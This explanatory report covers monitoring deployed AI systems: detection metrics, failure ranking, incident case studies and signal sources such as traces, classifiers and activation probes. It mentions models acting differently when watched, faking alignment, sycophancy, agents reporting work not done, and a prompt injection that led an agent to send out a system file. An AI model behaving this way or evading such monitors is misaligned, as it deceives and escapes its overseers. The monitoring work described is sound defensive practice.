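# Monitoring deployed AI systems and the organisations that run them without disturbing them

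## What it means to monitor a running AI system without disturbing it

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it repeatedly while it is in use, to learn whether it is failing or about to fail. The system includes the AI model (the trained program that produces text, code or decisions), the software around the model, the tools the model can operate and the people who use it. It counts as deployed even if its only users work for the company that built it. Monitoring can also cover that company, because an engineer who ships a faulty change or a manager who ignores a warning may cause the system to fail.

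Tests before release miss some AI failures that appear only in use. Monitoring a system in use can catch some of these, but it can also slow the service, change how the AI behaves, expose private conversations or distort the way staff work. Intrusiveness is the extent of this disturbance, and the problem is to detect failures early while keeping intrusiveness low.

### Failures that tests before release do not catch

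In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's Claude models, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. One was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, several layers of tests, and trial use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that users resumed after a long pause, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm it.

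Another of the three changes capped the length of answers through a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, but engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. A broader test might therefore have caught this failure before release. The idle-session bug was harder to catch with testing because it depended on how people used the product.

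OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, staff saw unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had missed, and the company suspended access while it built new safeguards. Both companies were writing about themselves and chose what to disclose, but they had little reason to exaggerate here, since each was admitting that its own tests had fallen short.

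Ordinary software monitoring tracks a service's availability, response time and error rate, which is not enough for a machine-learning system. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that such a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. They call these failures silent because no software error accompanies them.

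### The NIST definition and its six categories

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey gives two reasons why tests before release fall short. Testers mostly work in controlled environments, which lack the variety of real use. A model's output also typically varies even when the input does not, so a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

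Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and "monitoring" as any measurement in that period, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. It excludes measurements of the wider world, such as economic trends or the spread of AI models. It also doesn't cover monitoring the company that runs the system, although Rao and colleagues list the company's incentives and culture among the obstacles to monitoring.

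They sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column below gives one difficulty that they record for each.

| Category | Question | A recorded difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare outputs with are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
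| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Users ignore feedback requests, or only unhappy users answer |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour by a model is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Rules differ between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any single case |

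The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues concede. For example, when an AI system sends a customer's file to the wrong address, that is a functionality failure, and perhaps also a security and compliance failure.

The researchers drafted categories from an initial 23 papers. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one with 157 attendees. (These figures add up to 216, but the stated total is over 250.) They expanded the collection to 87 papers by following citations and workshop suggestions, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The result is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not include measurements of how often monitoring succeeds.

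Such measurements are scarce. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. They found no formal evaluation for 45 of the 78, and only an offline or controlled one for another 24. The remaining nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

### Inspection without damage in engineering

Engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft, pipelines and bridges long before AI systems existed. One way they learn how a part fails is to load it until it breaks, which is called destructive testing. *What Is Nondestructive Testing?*, an introduction by ASNT, the American professional society for the field, notes that engineers do this to sample pieces, because they can't break a bridge in use to confirm that it is safe. Non-destructive testing uses methods such as ultrasound, radiography and magnetic particles to find flaws while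 leaving the part fit for service, so inspectors can examine the actual wing or weld that people rely on.

The same division of labour works fairly well for AI. Before release, testers can test a copy of a model as hard as they like in a closed environment, much as engineers break a sample. Once customers depend on the service, the people monitoring it need methods that don't disrupt it.

According to *Challenges in Bridge Health Monitoring*, bridge evaluation in the United States starts with a periodic and usually visual inspection, which can do little about a flaw that starts or turns critical between visits. Engineers have therefore turned towards structural health monitoring, in which a permanent network of sensors tracks the structure around the clock. *Structural Health Monitoring* describes three steps: sensors measure the structure's response at regular intervals, engineers extract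 the features that damage would alter, and statistical analysis of those features gives the structure's current condition.

AI monitoring follows the same steps but uses different terms. Logs of what the system did replace the sensor readings. The equivalent of a damage-sensitive feature is a signal, which is anything observable that differs when a failure is present or approaching. The monitor is the program, model or person that examines the signals and judges whether something is wrong.

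*Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) points out that permanent sensors are exposed to the same weather and loads as the structure they monitor, whereas an inspector can keep portable equipment in a controlled room. Temperature, humidity, the amount of fuel on board an aircraft and the distance between the sensor and the damage can all affect a reading. Readings from an AI service also drift when nothing has failed, because the mix of users changes or the company updates the software.

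In engineering, more than 17,000 papers on structural health monitoring appeared between 2008 and 2017, yet *A Novel Runtime Algorithm for the Real-Time Analysis and Detection* calls the transfer to industrial practice disappointing. It cites the engineer Cawley's complaint that researchers work on simple beams and plates under controlled conditions and ignore false alarms. The nine live evaluations that Naveed and colleagues found suggest that AI monitoring is at a similar stage.

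The comparison fails in one important way, because observation can change behaviour. A bridge's cracks are the same length whether or not an engineer is present, but AI systems seem in some cases to operate differently under monitoring, as Rao and colleagues report, and the people who use and run those systems can certainly notice that someone is watching. This is called reactivity: a change in the behaviour of a person, an organisation or an AI because it is observed or believes that it is. While a non-destructive test of a weld only has to avoid damaging the weld, monitoring an AI service has to avoid disturbing at least four things: the service, the AI's behaviour, users' privacy and the conduct of staff.

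### What monitoring can disturb

Most obviously, monitoring can disturb the service itself. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an outage that began when the company installed a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements, across its computing clusters on 11 December 2024. The program caused every machine in a cluster to send demanding requests to the cluster's control software, and these requests took more work to handle in larger clusters. The control software collapsed under the load in most of the large clusters, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed or degraded for more than four hours. A trial on a test cluster the day before had not revealed the problem, because only clusters above a certain size were vulnerable. Engineers had checked how much memory and processor time the program would use, but not its load on the control software. Monitoring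 ordinarily has milder effects. It uses extra computing, and it delays answers wherever a check must finish before they go out.

Monitoring can also change how an AI behaves, even if the model cannot detect it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word when Claude was generating text. Whether the bug appeared depended partly on whether debugging tools were running, so an engineer who switched them on to study the bug could change its behaviour. The problem is harder when a model can detect monitoring and adjusts its behaviour in response.

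Users lose privacy when someone reads their conversations, and removing their names only partly solves the problem. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that the timestamps and activity details in an incident report about an AI system could help an outsider identify the user, even if the report names no one. Protecting privacy can also make faults harder to investigate. During the faults of August and September 2025, Anthropic's internal rules limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, which protected users but also kept engineers from the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

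Staff behave differently when they know what their managers are counting. Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major challenge. Under this law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The participants raised this as a concern and did not present a measured effect. In a hypothetical company that judges its teams by the number of incidents on record, a team could improve its figure by reporting fewer incidents, which is easier than having fewer.

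### Five measures of monitoring

Any judgement about whether monitoring is worth its intrusiveness needs some way of saying how well it works. Five measures do most of the work:

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a monitor flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures.
- Coverage is the share of activity that the monitoring can see at all.
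- Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the moment a responsible person knows of it.

Sensitivity, the share of failures that a monitor flags, is easy to confuse with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. When failures are rare, a monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but almost no precision.

Coverage limits what any monitor can detect. If half of all activity goes unrecorded and failures are equally common in both halves, even a perfect monitor will miss half of them. Such gaps are common. Participants in the NIST workshops said that employees use AI services through personal accounts their employer cannot see. Naveed and colleagues found no source that covered an entire production system, from the incoming data to the business process that uses the output.

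Detection delay varies greatly with the kind of failure. In the OpenAI outage, alerts reached engineers at 3:13 p.m., three minutes before customers felt any effect, and the engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. The repair still took until 7:38 because the overloaded control software had locked them out. The Anthropic faults of 2025 were harder to notice. On 5 August an error began sending some requests to the wrong servers, at first about 0.8% of those made to the model Claude Sonnet 4. Users complained early in the month, but Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, around three weeks or more after the error began. On 29 August a routine change to the distribution of traffic made the error more frequent, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests to that model.

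### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the first three measures interact. A company runs a service built on an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages. The service handles 1,000,000 sessions a month, each one a continuous piece of work. In 50 of them, the agent takes a serious unauthorised action. A cheap automatic check examines every session, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

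The check flags 90% of the 50 real failures, which is 45. It also flags 1% of the 999,950 harmless sessions, which is about 10,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious unauthorised action | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 989,950 | 999,950 |
| All sessions | about 10,045 | about 989,955 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 45 divided by 10,045, or about 0.45%. Roughly one flag in 223 points to a real failure.

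This may seem a strange result for a check that is wrong about only 1% of harmless sessions. The explanation lies in the base rate, the share of all sessions that contain a failure, which here is 50 in 1,000,000, or 0.00005. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

When failures are rare and false alarms far outnumber real ones, this is very close to *p* × *s*/*f*. In the example, *s*/*f* is 0.90/0.01, or 90, so a flagged session is about 90 times as likely as the average session to contain a failure. Since the average session has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing one, a flagged session's chance is still only about 0.45%.

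The formula also implies that the company should focus on reducing false alarms. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would lift precision only to about 0.50%, while halving the false-alarm rate would lift it to about 0.89%. For half of all flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0045%, or 45 false alarms in a month.

Accuracy, the share of sessions that the check judges correctly, would hide this. The check is right about 99% of the time, but a check that never flagged anything would be right 99.995% of the time and would find no failures.

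The lightweight check is still useful, because it narrows a million sessions to about 10,000 and keeps 45 of the 50 failures. Something or someone then has to examine those 10,000, and low precision makes that review more intrusive as well as more work. If a member of staff opened every flagged session, they would read about 220 harmless ones, some containing private material, for each unauthorised action they found.

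## Deciding which failures to look for and which signals show them early

A company cannot watch everything its AI system does with equal care, and each extra thing it watches makes the monitoring more intrusive. The people responsible therefore start by listing the ways the system could fail and ranking them. For each important failure, they look for the earliest observable change it would produce. They also estimate how quickly the failure develops after that change appears, since this determines how often someone has to check.

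### Listing and ranking failures

Reliability engineers developed a method for the first two steps in the late 1950s, when they were studying malfunctions in military systems. They call it failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a failure mode being any way in which a component or process step can fail to do its job. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Engineers break the system down into its functions, then identify the failure modes of each, their causes, and their effects both nearby and on the system as a whole. They score each failure mode on three scales, commonly from 1 to 10:

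- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence is how likely the failure is.
- Detectability is how hard the failure or its cause is to detect, so a high score means that it is easy to miss.

Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number. The analysis ends with proposals for preventing the worst failures or limiting their effects.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to training that uses human ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. The failure mode is a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. The cause is training that rewards answers which trick the human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. An extended version of FMEA ranks failures by criticality, usually a function of severity and probability. This failure ranks as extremely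 critical because its severity is catastrophic, even though its likelihood is low.

The risk priority number can mislead because very different failures can get the same number. In an invented example, an agent service's deletion of a customer's files without permission scores 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detectability, while writing needlessly long answers scores 2, 9 and 8. Multiplying the scores gives 144 for both, but nobody running the service would treat the two alike. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that most failures of AI agents are benign while a few are catastrophic, so an average over ordinary incidents is a poor guide to the worst ones. A simple safeguard is to watch for every failure above a chosen severity, whatever its risk priority number.

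The detectability score is useful for monitoring in its own right. Existing checks would probably miss a severe failure with a high score, so a new signal would add most there.

### An adaptation to AI agents

Engineers normally carry out FMEA while designing a system. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to sort what monitors have found in a running one. The paper keeps severity and probability but replaces detectability with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. Its four severity levels, taken from a US military safety standard, determine the response. Catastrophic failures stop automated processing, critical ones require human review before anyone relies on the output, marginal ones get periodic sampling, and software handles negligible ones.

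They tested this on an agent that checks company accounts, using synthetic financial documents for 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 of the companies, the agent processed one clean set of ten documents and one set with a single planted error. For the other 20, it processed only a clean set, making 220 runs in total. The agent had two known faults in the way its parts were connected. It read every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare.

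The monitors produced 10,453 findings, 10,057 of them from one monitor that fired about 46 times in every run because of the invoice fault. Boston and colleagues had expected the findings to differ between runs with planted errors and clean runs, but the two groups were indistinguishable because the agent misread every document in the same way.

The sorting step sent 243 findings to people and the rest to automated tracking, which the researchers present as a 43-fold cut in review work. This result is weaker than it sounds because 220 of the 243 findings came from a quirk of the test software, which counted hidden files and so expected 20 documents instead of ten. The sorting also used only severity levels, which the researchers had set beforehand for each monitor, so the experiment didn't test probability or exposure.

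A fault that affects every session can hide rarer failures from the monitors, so a team has to repair it before trusting monitors that report no other failures. Boston and colleagues expect a fault that appears only under certain conditions, such as very long documents, to hide failures only under those conditions. Their evidence comes from a single synthetic set-up, so how often faults hide other failures in real services is unknown.

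### How fast a failure develops

Maintenance engineers distinguish a potential failure, when a developing fault first becomes detectable, from a functional failure, when the part stops doing its job. The time between them is the P-F interval. According to Reliabilityweb's *RCM on condition task interval determination*, inspections must be closer together than this interval, and by convention spacing them at half the interval is usually enough.

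Suppose that the P-F interval is *T* and inspections are a time *I* apart. In the worst case the fault becomes detectable just after an inspection and goes unseen until the next one. That leaves:

time to act = *T* − *I*

Inspecting at half the interval therefore leaves at least half of it for the response. If the repair takes longer than that, inspections have to be more frequent.

Maintenance World explains that the average time between failures is no guide to how often to inspect. A failure that happens once in ten years but takes two days to develop still needs a daily check.

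The rule assumes a reasonably consistent P-F interval, which AI services may not have. Anthropic's August 2025 misrouting error stayed small for more than three weeks, then grew sharply within two days. Checks planned around the first three weeks would have been too infrequent to catch the sharp rise in time, so it is safer to plan for the shortest plausible interval.

Some failures happen too quickly for periodic inspections to prevent. An agent can request a password and delete a database within seconds. Pan and colleagues therefore want an independent checkpoint that examines an agent's tool calls, requests for credentials and outgoing messages before they take effect, and that the agent can't switch off.

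### Leading and lagging signals

A leading signal changes before the harm occurs, or at least before anyone reports it. Lagging signals, such as complaints and incident reports, come afterwards. They are often better evidence, because something has visibly gone wrong for someone, but they come too late to prevent that harm.

Accuracy is often a lagging signal too. A model that predicts which customers will leave can only be checked once they have left or stayed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes how such delays force monitoring teams to rely on proxies, which are indirect signs that a model may be failing.

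For agents, several proxies are already present in ordinary records:

- Overrides, where a user or member of staff reverses what the agent did, can show that its judgement is getting worse before anyone complains.
- Retries and tool errors rise when an outside service changes its interface. The agent may still finish its tasks for a while, but its sessions get longer.
- Odd tool sequences are steps that look ordinary one at a time but don't fit the task together, such as opening payroll records during a request to book a meeting room.
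- Changes in output length can reveal that the model has begun to behave differently, even if each answer is acceptable.

The last of these comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026). In one of its examples, a composite of several companies' experiences, a system starts writing longer responses, which take up storage and slow the service. Nobody has set an alert for length, and the team finds out three weeks later while going through old support tickets.

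Bajaj also collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public records, and classed 53% of them as silent, meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. The figure is only a rough indication because the sample is small, it omits failures that never became public, and she describes one category as always silent in the abstract but as merely delayed in the main text.

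Leading signals are ambiguous. Leest and colleagues describe an online shop where page visits by younger users suddenly drop, setting off an alert in a model that predicts customer losses. The shop may be running a campaign aimed at older customers, in which case the engineers only need to wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so the engineers need other information, such as the marketing calendar or the error logs, to tell them apart. Much of this information is easy to collect and doesn't require anyone to read a customer's messages.

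A first version of the list for the invented agent service with 1,000,000 sessions a month might look like this. The times are also invented, and a real company would estimate them from its own records.

| Failure | Early signal | Where it appears | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes a serious unauthorised action | Request for a credential or target outside the task | Tool-call log | Seconds |
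| Outside tool changes and the agent's calls start to fail | More errors and retries, longer sessions | Tool-call log | 4 hours |
| Agent reports work that it has not done | Final message mentions steps missing from the log | Final message and tool-call log | 1 day |
| Software update makes answers worse | Change in answer length and overrides compared with the old version | Output statistics for each version | 2 days |
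| Staff approve flagged sessions without reading them | Shorter review times, almost no rejections | Records of the review queue | 4 weeks |

By the half-interval rule, the company would look at tool errors every two hours and at the review queue every fortnight. But for the unauthorised actions in the first row, it has to choose whether to run the cheap check before or after the agent acts. An overnight check flags 45 of the month's 50 cases, but only after the agent has acted. Running the same check beforehand could stop those 45, but it would also interrupt about 10,000 harmless sessions. The check's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same either way, so the company can't decide when to run it from those two figures alone.

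### OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

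OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk before, but its release process had no evaluation for it. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and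 released the model.

The favourable numbers were less independent of the training than they may have seemed. The training had rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings among its measures of success. A model trained this way would probably do well on that measure whether or not its answers were good for users.

OpenAI now considers the decision wrong, but the testers' unease is easier to interpret in hindsight. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates also felt slightly off but turned out to be harmless, so we don't know how often this signal gives a false alarm.

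OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and has committed to blocking a launch on qualitative evidence even when the A/B test looks good.

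### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had the opposite problem. Its users complained from the start, but their complaints didn't point to any one cause. Three faults overlapped. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, which were configured for very long inputs. The second was a configuration error that, from 25 August, put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. The third was a bug that sometimes made Claude lose its most probable next word, and a software change exposed it at about the same time. A workaround had hidden that bug since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

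The signals included users' reports, Anthropic's regular evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. Anthropic attributed the first reports to normal variation, and when negative reports jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routine traffic change. The evaluations did not show what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

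Averages would have hidden the first fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that correctly routed requests pass a quality test 90% of the time and misrouted ones 60%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.24 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Comparing the two types of server would show the full 30-point gap. Some users could also fare much worse than the average, because a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing, so the reports seemed contradictory.

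The growing number and persistence of complaints finally led Anthropic to investigate. Users helped again after engineers had reversed the third fault for one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, on 4 September, by reporting problems with an older model, Opus 3, that matched the same bug. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), adds Opus 3 to the incident on 12 September.

Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. This signal is hardly intrusive, because a program can count Thai letters in answers to English questions without anyone reading the answers. The company also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where they could catch a routing error that never occurs in a test environment.

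### Finding failures that nobody listed

FMEA depends on someone thinking of the failure first. In both of these cases, users' reactions helped to expose what the company's own tests had missed, and OpenAI has since tried to search such reactions systematically. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes the method, which works on past conversations and does not touch the live service:

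1. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models.
2. AI models acting as judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
3. The judges consider whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change. They describe the problem, quote the evidence and can rate its severity from 0 to 7.
4. The judges group similar problems together, so that recurring ones stand out.

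In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT neither asked what the user meant nor suggested a backup before writing code that deleted whole rows. The mistake came to light only when the user ran the code and complained that the data was gone. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, but after several hours the user learned that it could not do the work at all. A third user grew irritated because ChatGPT had ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help. Each of those messages was harmless alone, so checking answers one at a time would have missed the problem.

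Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to break OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. This would be a weak signal for an alarm. In the running example, a session flagged by the cheap check is about 90 times as likely as the average session to contain a serious failure. But the cheap check looks for one known kind of failure, while a worsening mood can point to many kinds, including some that nobody has described yet, so mood makes more sense as a way of choosing where to search.

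In one test, Sheahan gave the judges no list of failures to look for, and they reproduced known differences between models, for example that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. In another, the judges assessed conversations that human experts had labelled. As a judge, GPT-5 did better than the older model o3, which did better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at judging how serious they were.

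Neither test shows how many unknown failures the method misses. The first checked it against differences that people had already noticed. Bad behaviour was more common in the labelled set than it is in real traffic, so a larger share of the judges' alarms would be false in ordinary use. Sheahan doesn't report how common violations were in either group of conversations, only that one rate was about double the other. Users who withhold their data are missing, and they may use ChatGPT differently.

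Worsening user sentiment is also an unreliable sign of failures that users enjoy. The sycophantic update of April 2025 did well with the people who tried it, and someone who has just been praised for a bad plan has no immediate reason to sound upset. Sheahan stresses that OpenAI does not treat sentiment as a goal for its models. If it did, it would risk repeating the mistake it made with thumbs-up ratings. The signal would also lose its value, because a model trained to keep people cheerful could fail without upsetting them.

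The method provides even less evidence when an agent runs for hours on its own, because nobody is there to react. The first signs of trouble then have to come from the records of what the agent did.

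## Collecting signals from the running system

Even when an agent works for hours on its own, a company can collect signals from users, the text that enters and leaves the service, traces of tool calls, the operating system and network, the model's written reasoning, and the numbers inside the model. These sources differ in what they reveal, how much they slow the service and how much private material they expose.

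### User feedback and the gateway

Ratings and complaints add almost no computation and delay no answers. They also expose little private data if the company reads only the conversations that users choose to send in. They can show whether the result was useful to the person who asked for it, which the system's logs often can't. But users can report only the problems they notice. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight will notice a wrong date, but not that the agent also copied their address book.

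Requests to the model and its answers pass through a server called the gateway. Software there can copy all of this text without changing the model, but the copy then contains everything the user typed. Copying costs little, but checking the copies can be expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that having a second language model check every exchange can double the cost if it is about as capable as the first.

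Anthropic monitors its models with classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. It was meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, that version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

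Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced separate classifiers for questions and answers with a single classifier that checks both together. People hired to attack the system then found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair.

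The gateway shows what a user asked an agent to do and what the agent reported back, but not necessarily what the agent did in between.

### Traces of tool calls

A trace is a linked record of the timed steps, called spans, that a system took to handle one request. Many companies record traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that now has conventions for AI. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that these conventions make each agent run, model call and tool call a span. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) adds spans for when one agent hands work to another. Its spans can hold a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from the text, so engineers can tell whether two records concern the same prompt without storing the prompt itself.

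*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that tracing increased the time to complete a request by only 0.1%, but the traces were large, averaging 4.6 MB per request and reaching 27 MB. If every session of the invented agent service produced an average trace, the company would accumulate 4.6 terabytes a month, much of it private.

Some agents are closed products whose code the company can't change. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) collects the same events from outside these agents by routing their model and tool calls through an intermediary program and recording their actions in the sandbox, the isolated environment where they run.

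A complete trace doesn't always explain a failure. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes how an out-of-date item in an agent's memory at step 3 may not cause a failure until step 18. Standard spans don't record how old the item was, so the trace shows the failure at step 18 but not its origin at step 3. Naveed and colleagues found that tracing a fault to its origin among many components was the most common difficulty, appearing in 31 sources.

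### Operating-system and network records

An agent's tool-call traces usually come from its own software, so they contain only what that software reports. If the agent runs a script, the trace may record that the script ran successfully but not which files it changed. The script has to go through the operating system to change files or make network connections, so the operating system's records can supply what the trace omits.

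AgentSight, a tool that Zheng, Yu and colleagues describe in *AgentSight* (2025), collects such records with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It captures the text that the agent exchanges with its model, at the point where the encryption software handles it in readable form. It also captures events such as programs starting and files opening, and follows any further programs that the agent launches. AgentSight then links text to events in three ways:

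- It traces each program back to the agent that started it.
- It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response.
- It matches file names, addresses and commands in the response with those in the events.

In a test of AgentSight, hidden instructions on a web page led a programming agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model processed these and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate.

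Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown by running three programming tasks three times each, with and without AgentSight. The tasks took 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% longer, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (2026) later tested AgentSight on similar tasks with a newer agent and found increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The paper's own tracer, also called AgentLoupe, labels events to track what caused them, and it slowed the same tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. With the labelling partly switched off, one task finished 0.1% faster than with no tracer. A tracer is unlikely to speed up a program, so small differences in these tests may be due to chance.

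A 3% slowdown is acceptable for many services, but exposing data may not be. Readable copies of an agent's traffic can include passwords, customer files and anything else the agent handled. The records also cover only what happens on the machine, so if the agent asks another company's service to delete a file, the tracer can capture the request but not the deletion.

### Chain of thought

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before or between its answers and actions, can reveal why an agent is about to do something. For example, if a tool-call log shows that an agent opened a payroll file, the chain of thought might show that the agent mistook the file for a meeting schedule.

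The model writes its reasoning text anyway, so recording it requires little more than storage. Reading it takes more computation, because another language model did the judging in every source that Naveed and colleagues found using reasoning text for detection. The text can also reveal more than the conversation, because a model may write down guesses about a user's health or finances that it leaves out of its answer. A monitor that reads the reasoning misses anything the model works out without writing it down, and the text may become less informative once developers rely on it.

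### Activation probes

A language model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers while the model runs, without altering them.

The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w*, adds the results and adds a constant *b*:

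score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

A standard function, σ(score) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe raises a flag if that number exceeds a threshold. Suppose a probe has only two activations, 0.8 and −0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1.5. The score is 1.6 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.6, which the function turns into about 0.65. If the threshold is 0.9, the probe doesn't raise a flag.

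Training a probe means finding weights that separate harmful from harmless text:

1. Researchers gather examples and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. They run the model on the examples and save its activations.
3. A program adjusts the probe's weights repeatedly to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The model itself doesn't change.
4. The researchers set the threshold using separate examples, according to how they weigh missed harm against false alarms.

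The third step is harder if the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, because each label describes the whole exchange. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, of which only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, since half of the labels say "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving some tokens more influence on training than others. They average the score over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag, and then give token *t* this weight in the training error:

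influence of token *t* = exp(average score at *t*) / sum of exp(average score) over all tokens

Low-scoring tokens barely count, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. This is useful because a single flag would cut off the rest of the answer.

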